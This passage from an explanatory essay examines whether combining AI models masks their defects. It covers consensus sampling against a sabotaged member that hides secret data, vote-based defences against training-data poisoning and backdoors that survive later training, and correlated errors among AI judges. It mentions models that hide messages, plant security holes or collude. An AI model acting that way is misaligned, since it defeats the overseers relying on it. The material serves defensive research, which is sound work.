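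Disagreement overstates masking, however, because two networks that give different wrong labels disagree and yet both fail. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, instead compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted how often two models were both right or both wrong. If mistakes were independent, two models with the average accuracy of 75.6% would be both right or both wrong on about 63% of images. The actual figure was about 25 percentage points higher, according to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020). By the joint-failure formula, this corresponds to an error correlation, ρ, of about 0.68. Two typical models would fail together on roughly 18% of images, compared with 6% under independence.

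Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) later found that a new random seed provides less masking than other changes to training. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, they paired a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with models that differed from it in various ways, and counted the images that only one of the two got right. Pairs that differed only in their random seed had the fewest such images. The number rose with changes to the training settings, then to the architecture, then to the training objective, and was highest for models trained on different data. ResNet-50 alone was 76.5% accurate. Combining it with a 75.5% accurate model trained with a different objective on different data raised accuracy to 83.4%.

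These averages provide little evidence about rare, harmful behaviour, and none about a deliberately sabotaged member. Two newer methods offer guarantees for such cases.

### How consensus sampling works

Two sound models will seldom write exactly the same long answer, so a simple vote between models is of little use for long answers. Consensus sampling instead compares how likely each model is to produce a given answer. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would produce that answer. Kalai and colleagues treat an answer as safer if several models could have produced it with similar probability.

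The designers have k models and choose two numbers: s, the number of models they expect to be sound, and R, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt has four steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models assigns to that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. The result is the chance of accepting the answer.
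4. Return the answer if it is accepted, and otherwise start again. After R failed attempts, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose there are three models and the designers expect two to be sound, so k = 3 and s = 2. Models A and B are sound, while C has a defect that shows on a particular input. Only three answers to that input are possible.

| Answer | A | B | C | Average of all three | Average of the two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
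|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good answer | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.347 | 0.245 | 71% |
| Second good answer | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.347 | 0.245 | 71% |
| Harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.307 | 0.010 | 3% |

If the designers picked a model at random and used its output, they would get the harmful answer 31% of the time. With consensus sampling and R = 5, they get it 1.9% of the time and no answer 3.1% of the time. Using A alone would produce the harmful answer only 1% of the time, but the designers do not know that A is sound.

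Changing C's probabilities makes little difference. The two lowest probabilities for the harmful answer come from A and B, so raising C's probability for that answer above 0.90 achieves nothing. Even if C gives the good answers no probability at all, the abstention rate only rises to 5%.

### The bound and its proof

Let U be any set of harmful answers. A model's risk is the probability that it produces an answer in U. Kalai and colleagues prove that

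risk of the ensemble ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

The bound holds for every possible U, so nobody has to define harm in advance.

The proof starts with the probability that a single attempt produces a given answer, which is the answer's average probability across all k models. Step 3 multiplies this by the average of the answer's s lowest probabilities and divides by the average of all k. The averages over all k cancel, so the chance that one attempt produces and returns the answer is the average of its s lowest probabilities.

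That average cannot exceed the average over any other group of s models, including the s models with the lowest risk. Adding up all the answers in U shows that the probability that one attempt returns a harmful answer is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Over R attempts, the probability is at most R times that average risk. In the example, the bound is 5 × 1% = 5%. The actual probability is lower, at 1.9%, because the algorithm usually accepts an answer before the fifth attempt.

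By similar reasoning, a sabotaged model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per answer, or about 2.3 bits when R = 4.

Kalai and colleagues tried this with 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a 67-bit fictitious credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with R = 1 to zero with R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of harmful images could be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they assigned identical probabilities to every image, while separately trained models would agree less.

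### Why sound models must overlap

Consensus sampling gives an answer only if the sound models could plausibly have produced it. The overlap between two models is the lower of their two probabilities for each possible answer, added up over all answers. A and B in the example overlap by 0.44 + 0.44 + 0.01 = 0.89. Two models that never write the same text have an overlap of zero, even if both are harmless.

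If two of three models are sound and overlap by 0.2, the algorithm abstains with a probability of at most 0.9^R, where R is the number of attempts. It takes 44 attempts to bring this limit below 1%, and the ensemble's risk could then be up to 44 times that of the sound models. Kalai and colleagues consider a multiple like this tolerable when the risk is sabotage, because a sound model should almost never hide messages or plant security holes. They also prove that no other method can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk.

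This limit on abstention requires most of the models to be sound, but the bound on risk holds even if only one is sound and s = 1. In that case, however, a single hostile model could block every answer by assigning zero probability to whatever the others generate.

Long, free-form text is the hardest case. Small differences, such as a preference for one kind of punctuation, can add up until each model assigns the other's text a tiny probability. In earlier experiments, even language models trained in the same way had little overlap. Overlap is more likely when there are few reasonable answers, as with a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

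Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap. Large models could supply short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the answer, or developers could train the large models to stay close to the small one. Either approach would make the members more alike, and perhaps their defects too. Two copies of one model overlap completely and have the same defects. Consensus sampling needs members that agree on good answers but have different defects, and training them separately does not ensure that agreement.

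The method has other limits, most of which its inventors point out. If every model is likely to give a harmful answer, the ensemble is too. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so risk and leaked information can build up over many uses. Some harms, such as those that arise only over many interactions, cannot be captured by a fixed set of harmful answers. The algorithm also tends to discard an excellent answer that only one model could have written, since that model might be the sabotaged one.

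### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. If all R attempts fail, it keeps up to s of the rejected answers with the highest chance of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, and it returns the answer with the largest total.

This adds a term to the bound:

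risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ_U

Here (1 − Z)^R is the probability that the original algorithm would have abstained, and ρ_U is the chance that the fallback returns a harmful answer. The extra term shrinks as R grows, but only slowly if the models barely overlap. The fallback can also favour a sabotaged model. In the example with A, B and C, it would return the harmful answer whenever that answer was among those kept, because C's 0.90 is the highest probability in the table.

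The variant's designers tested it with simulated unsafe models, and counted a response as safe if a safe model had produced it.

| | Original algorithm | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Response from a safe model | 20% | 83% |
| No response | 72% | 0% |
| Response from an unsafe model | 8% | 17% |
| Response from a safe model, when unsafe models collude | 1% | 68% |
| No response, when unsafe models collude | 83% | 0% |
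| Response from an unsafe model, when unsafe models collude | 16% | 32% |

The variant is much more useful, but it returns about twice as many responses from unsafe models. The original algorithm may be the better choice where a harmful answer is much worse than no answer.

### Votes among models trained on separate data

Another guarantee covers training data that an attacker has tampered with, or poisoned. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k parts that share no examples. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding or removing one example does not move any others. The method trains one classifier on each part and predicts the class that gets the most votes.

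Each example affects only one member, so adding or removing one example can change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two.

Suppose 60 members vote for one class and 30 for another. An attacker must change at least 15 votes to force a tie at 45 each. The result is therefore guaranteed to survive any 15 insertions or deletions if ties go to the original winner, or any 14 if they go to the rival. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part, so the vote can withstand seven altered examples under either rule.

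This guarantee doesn't depend on how clever the attack is or on anyone detecting it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, which are planted defects that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, provided that the attacker cannot install one without poisoning the training data. The result is guaranteed not to change, but it may still be wrong, since every member will learn from a misleading pattern that runs through the whole dataset.

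More parts allow larger guarantees but leave each member with less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs.

| Data | Parts | Average accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions that at least half of results withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
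| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

The results on digits show how strong masking can be. When the training images are split into 3,000 parts, each member is trained on only about 20 images and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples, and splitting them into more parts lowers both the accuracy and the guarantee.

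Later methods give stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) trains members on overlapping sets built from smaller parts, which raises the share of results with a given guarantee by up to about five percentage points. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. The original guarantee assumes that one changed example can flip a member's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels each member can withstand. If the members are robust, dividing the data into a few large parts can give a stronger guarantee than using many small ones.

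Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend the method to ensembles of language models, which vote on each token or on short phrases. In one test, they divided 50,000 examples of AI agents using software tools into 500 parts and further trained a separate copy of the same small language model on each part. For at least half of the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble choose a different tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without the extra training. Running all 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds, versus 0.3 seconds for one model.

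Voting also helped where the guarantee no longer applied. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to train models on human preferences, far more than a 20-member ensemble can provably withstand. In all 24 settings they compared, the attack succeeded less often against the ensemble than against a single model. In the setting where the single model was most vulnerable, the success rate fell from 49% to 6%.

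### When every member starts from one base model

The guarantee depends on each member learning only from its own part of the data. If all members start from a base model that an attacker has poisoned, they can all inherit the same defect. In the 60-to-30 example, a single change to the base model's training data could in principle alter all 60 votes, so the guarantee does not cover such changes.

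The 500 members in the tool-use experiment all started from the same model. The figure of 249 therefore applies only to the examples used for further training, not to the data used to train the original model.

Further training does not reliably remove such a defect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models whose initial training data was 0.1% poisoned. With one kind of trigger, 32 attempts set off the backdoor at least once in 92% of cases after the first stage of further training, and in 93% after two more stages. With another trigger, the rate was only about 10–14%. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so ordinary testing might not have revealed the problem. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later training sometimes erases a backdoor and sometimes leaves it partly or wholly intact. Kurita,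 Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed that an attacker can plant a lasting defect by altering a model's weights directly, even with limited knowledge of the later training.

Sharing an ancestor can still be worthwhile if that ancestor is trustworthy. In another version of their method, Levine and Feizi let all members share what a network had learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and divided up only the labels. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 45% to 89%, and at least half of the results could withstand 392 changed labels. But this guarantee no longer covered tampering with the images themselves, since every member had learned from all of them.

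### Enough sound members on each input

Both methods work on one input at a time, so different members can be the sound ones on different inputs. Suppose three models each have a defect that shows on 1% of inputs, and no two defects show on the same input. No model is entirely sound, but on any given input at least two are. This is complementation, except that a majority vote among three models needs two sound members, while a hybrid plant often needs only one working copy of a gene.

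Overlapping defects can leave too few sound models. If three models each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 0.03% of inputs. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to between 0.31% and 0.92%, depending on how often all three fail at once.

On those inputs, consensus sampling with s = 2 can fail badly. Suppose B has the same defect as C in the earlier example and so assigns the same probabilities. With five attempts, the ensemble now returns the harmful answer 81% of the time. Setting s = 1 would reduce this to 4%, but the ensemble would give no answer 56% of the time.

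Neither method can determine how many models are sound on a given input, so the designers must choose s without knowing that number. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that assuming s of the models are safe is "neither trivial nor inherently justified".

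## The case that separately built systems fail together

Voting and consensus sampling both need enough sound members on each input, and separate development does not guarantee that. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether separately built systems fail independently, first with programs written by students and more recently with AI models. In nearly every test, the systems failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. It is less settled how much protection combining them still gives, and the amount varies a good deal between experiments.

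### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known of these tests in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students in advanced computer science classes separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task originally came from an aerospace company. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and calculates whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. One condition is whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius.

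All the students worked from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered questions only by email. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

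Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the other 21 failed at least once (some later accounts say 24 did). The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many.

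| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The overlap extended across the two universities, so shared teaching does not explain it. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

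### Why the failures coincided

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and two small angles that differ noticeably can have almost the same cosine.

Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those.

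Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, made several of the same mistakes as the others. In a questionnaire, the students gave similar answers about which parts of the problem they had found hardest.

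*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later traced each failure of the same programs to its fault. Some programs failed together because their programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Others failed on the same inputs even though their programmers had made apparently different errors, because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution at once.

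The comparison with genetics is weaker here. Unlike maize lines with different broken genes, two programs with different faults may not compensate for each other's faults. Evidence that their faults differ is therefore not enough to show that they will fail in different cases.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis, who co-invented N-version programming, criticised the experiment for years, as did three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

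The critics blamed the overlap on careless work, citing a casual programming process and classroom programmers. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of the critics' own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), although those test inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The critics most often cited a different UCLA experiment, whose failure rates had not been published.

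Some critics thought that 200 test cases were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 cases only screened programs for the experiment. In a separate study of eight programs, Leveson and Timothy Shimeall had also found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. People who write tests may overlook the same special cases as the programmers.

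In the UCLA experiment that the critics favoured, six teams each wrote a flight-control program, and only one pair of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that the number of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, which the UCLA team had not reported. They also argued that the programs could hardly have differed much, because the 64-page specification laid down algorithms and intermediate results, while the specification in their own experiment had described only what the program should do.

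Joseph argued that if two of three programs fail but give different wrong answers, the system can at least detect the problem, because no wrong answer has a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has still failed if it produces no result when one is needed. Whether that counts as failure depends on the application. A railway system in the Gothenburg area ran two programs side by side and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed, which was inconvenient but safe. An aircraft in flight may have no equivalent safe response. For AI models, too, failing together is less dangerous if the wrong answers differ and the ensemble can abstain.

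A group led by NASA, which included Kelly, repeated the experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The teams had used methods close to those that critics said would restore independence, but the group still rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Other objections are stronger, since all these experiments used students and fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson themselves said that their result might not extend to other applications.

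### One good program or several

In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote among three programs failed on an average of about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. Voting therefore removed around 94% of the failures, but if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million.

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued from the evidence that several diverse versions are more reliable than one carefully made version and pay for themselves in the long run, especially where failure is costly. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program would have to be about 17 times as reliable as the average one to match the average trio.

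Six of the 27 programs never failed, but recognising them in advance is hard. The average program would pass a new set of 200 random tests about 87% of the time, and even the worst would pass about 14% of the time. A vote protects against choosing badly when testing cannot tell the good programs from the rest. Anyone choosing between models that may have hidden defects faces the same problem.

The main argument against building several versions was cost. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) cites a 2001 analysis in which Lui Sha concluded that a team with limited time and money should almost always write one reliable program rather than three that vote. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, accepted that experiments had shown diverse software to be more reliable than a single version "on average". That average gain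 does not show whether the same money would have bought more reliability if spent another way.

### Programs written by AI

AI has made additional versions of a program cheap, which weakens the objection that they cost too much, but the versions still don't fail independently. Ron and colleagues repeated the missile experiment with 48 programs written in Python, Rust or Pascal by five agent systems running models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Voting removed only about two-thirds of the failures, compared with 94% in the original experiment.

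Much of this overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions concern whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains all three. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems, although none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

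The results look very much like the effect of a single shared defect. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios would include at least two of the 18, and majority votes in those trios would go wrong on those inputs. In the experiment, 5,452 trios had at least one failure, and no trio failed on more than 419 inputs.

On this reading, a random program has a 37.5% chance of having the defect, and a random trio has a 31% chance of showing it. The vote was very good at masking faults peculiar to one program, including those of a program that failed on 10,469 inputs by itself, but it barely masked the fault that many programs shared. Only about 5% of trios would consist entirely of defective programs, so a rule that needed just one correct program would have done much better if there had been a way to tell which program was correct.

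Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve language models each wrote several solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of about 21 unusual cases, such as the largest permitted input.

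About 66% of pairs of faulty solutions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on the ordinary tests, and 72% did on the unusual cases. Part of this excess reflects differences in difficulty between tests, because the chance calculation assumed that all tests within each group were equally hard.

Nogueira and colleagues measured reliability as the share of cases in which the code passed every test. Reliability rose from 0.88 for a single solution to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, the gain was only about a quarter of what independence would have given. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

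The choice of models mattered much more. The pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five. Even so, no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The most reliable pairing scored 0.97.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, most of a group of 34 programs contained the same mistake, although the group had 16 different patterns of failed tests. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions, ignoring where the values lay. Different patterns of failure on a test set can therefore have a common cause, and the patterns may not differ on new inputs.

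Both experiments probably overstate some things and understate others. Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems that nearly all the models solved or nearly all failed, and did not test the largest models available. Contest problems have precise specifications with one correct behaviour. Specifications for real projects are often vaguer, which gives separate developers more chances to misread a requirement in the same way.

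### The same wrong answers

Language models that answer questions can fail together by both being wrong or, more specifically, by giving the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the disagreement shows that there is an error, but identical wrong answers can be mistaken for confirmation.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which covered 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, which covered 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

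Agreement expected from random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because writers of multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. Two people who did not know the answer would probably also agree more often than chance. The size of the overlap still matters for an ensemble, whatever its cause, because shared wrong answers can form a majority.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often when both were wrong. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect: a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 percentage points more often when both were wrong, whereas having the same maker added about 2 points. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even when their makers and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues also found that one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer,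 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the two.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) uses a different measure of similarity. Two models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. The paper's measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options, not just its final choice. By this measure, too, more capable models make more similar mistakes.

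In AI-written programs, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models had the most distinctive failures and the weakest failed most alike. The studies differ in their tasks, measures and models, any of which could explain the conflict. It is too early to conclude that better models always fail more alike, but there is little reason to expect progress alone to make their failures independent.

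Shared mistakes also distort evaluation. Developers increasingly use AI judges, models that grade or compare the outputs of other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest, less accurate models looked better than they were, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues likewise found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

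The same problem could arise when one model checks another's code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that models with common origins will tend to share blind spots when they write, defend and attack software, but notes that nobody has yet measured this across all three roles.

### A panel of nine judges

Kohli tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair came with labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct.

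The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer, so even a rule that required unanimity would have accepted it. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

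Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks and compared the panel with its best member.

| Task | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Expected majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (main test) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| The same question with other sentences | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Which of two hypotheses fits better? | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
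| Which of two AI answers is better? | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel was not meaningfully better than its best member, and it was clearly worse on three of the four tasks. In the main test, removing any one of the six judges made the panel more accurate. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers hardly changed the effective number of votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it slightly, to 1.94.

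The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel because Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best judge, and a developer would not normally have those for new questions. But the table also shows how much overlapping errors hurt the panel. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their mistakes independently, the panel would have beaten the best judge every time.

### Questions that every model misses

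Chen measured the co-failure rate, β, for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including the strongest models available in mid-2026. All 67 models gave wrong answers to the same 17 problems in a set of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Even a perfect method of choosing between the models' answers could therefore have reached at most 94.8% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

Chen compared this rate with predictions based on the correlations between pairs of models. A standard statistical model with one common factor predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of problems, and a more detailed version that used each pair's correlation separately predicted 2.3%. The true rate was more than twice the prediction. When Chen drew smaller groups from the 67, the gap was absent for two models and grew steadily with group size, so some problems seem to make every model fail at once.

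The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. The 95% confidence interval for the co-failure rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The estimate also depends heavily on the statistical method. An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the gap at 32 times because it used the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong scores instead of the correlation between underlying tendencies to fail, which the statistical model required. Chen later corrected the error.

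The results on other tasks depended heavily on the form of the answer.

| Task | Questions | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Harder mathematics | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science, free response | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The last two rows use questions from the same collection. When 52 models chose from a list of options, each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options from 79 questions and had the models write their own answers, ten of the questions were missed by every model.

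Luck probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss is about one in three million. A zero in the table therefore does not mean that each question had a model that knew the answer. A lucky guess is of little use to an ensemble, because nothing distinguishes it from the other guesses. Free-form answers give a more realistic picture of when no member can contribute anything useful.

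### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, all of this could happen simply because some inputs are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this explanation by using disagreement among the 100 human labellers as a measure of difficulty. The more evenly they split over a sentence pair, the harder it presumably is.

Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty and simulated judges that had the real judges' error rates at each level but otherwise erred independently. In the main test, a majority of nine such judges would have been right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real panel. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between independent and actual performance, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels instead of three. Across the datasets, between 66% and 87% of the gap remained unexplained.

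A second check gave a similar result. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves the error rates and the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

These results show that difficulty for people explains little of the overlap. They do not rule out Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, which concerns difficulty for the systems. A sentence that people find easy may be hard for language models in general, and inputs on which all nine judges fail are difficult in that sense almost by definition. The 6.8% figure does not measure how much of the overlap would disappear if an unrelated kind of system joined the panel.

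When all nine judges were wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. This suggests that difficulty was not the only cause, since hard questions alone would not obviously push every judge towards the same label. A more likely explanation is a shared bias, which could come from similar training data or methods.

Some other shared failures come from faults in the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and examined the ten that the fewest models answered correctly. Two required a government resolution that the prompt did not include. One depended on a court ruling more recent than the models' training data, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". As models improve, questions like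 these will probably make up a larger share of their remaining errors, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are.

### What a vote can still add

Combining models can still improve accuracy when their errors are partly correlated. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and their majority vote reached 72.0%. The gain was larger for Colombian law, where the average model scored about 75% and the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%. That vote beat 11 of the 15 models, even though models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. It still fell short of the best model, which scored 90.5%.

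A group's majority vote can be less accurate than its best model, and one reason is that two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models. On hard questions, the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group. On easier questions, the gap was about 2 points.

When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, the result reversed. Three different models beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and the advantage appeared in all 60 splits of the data. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. On mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more strongly correlated, the advantage shrank to 2 points and was not statistically significant.

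A developer who knows which model is best may therefore gain little from a vote on ordinary questions. That reasoning does not apply to hidden defects, because the model with the highest test score may still have a rare, harmful behaviour. Most of the language-model experiments measured common mistakes, on questions that a typical model misses perhaps 10–40% of the time, so they provide only indirect evidence about rare defects. The two missile experiments provide closer evidence, since a typical program's failure rate was well below 0.1%. Voting removed most of the failures in both, but one widely shared mistake defeated the vote in nearly a third of the trios of programs that coding agents produced.

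The Colombian results also show that a majority vote can discard correct answers. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the correct answer, sometimes no doubt by luck. On about 14% of all the questions, at least one model was correct but the vote did not select its answer.

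## The case that the combination rule decides

The majority vote on Colombian law was wrong on some questions that at least one member had answered correctly, so part of its error came from how it combined the answers. This suggests a third position, which gives less weight to the members' training and more to how designers combine the outputs. On this view, whether a model's defect is recessive or dominant depends on the combination rule, because the same defect can be harmless under one rule and decisive under another.

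The designers of an ensemble can choose its combination rule without knowing which member has a defect, whereas a plant breeder has little control over dominance.

### Four rules for one decision

Suppose three models each judge whether to allow an action, such as sending a payment. When the action is dangerous, some may notice the danger and refuse while the others miss it and approve. A veto rule blocks the action if any model refuses, and a majority vote blocks it if at least two refuse. A third rule follows one model picked at random, and a fourth allows the action if any model approves. The table gives the chance that the dangerous action goes ahead.

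| Rule | One member misses the danger | Two members miss it | All three miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random member | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| One approval suffices | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If any member can veto an action, a missed danger is recessive, because it has no effect unless every member misses it. If one approval is enough for the action to proceed, a missed danger is dominant, because it has an effect even when only one member misses it. Under a majority vote, it has an effect only when a majority misses it. If one member is picked at random to decide, the effect is intermediate and grows on average in proportion to the number of defective members, as with a gene for which one broken copy does half the damage of two.

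The last column is the same for every rule. The choice of rule matters only when the members disagree, so it can't make up for a defect that all of them share.

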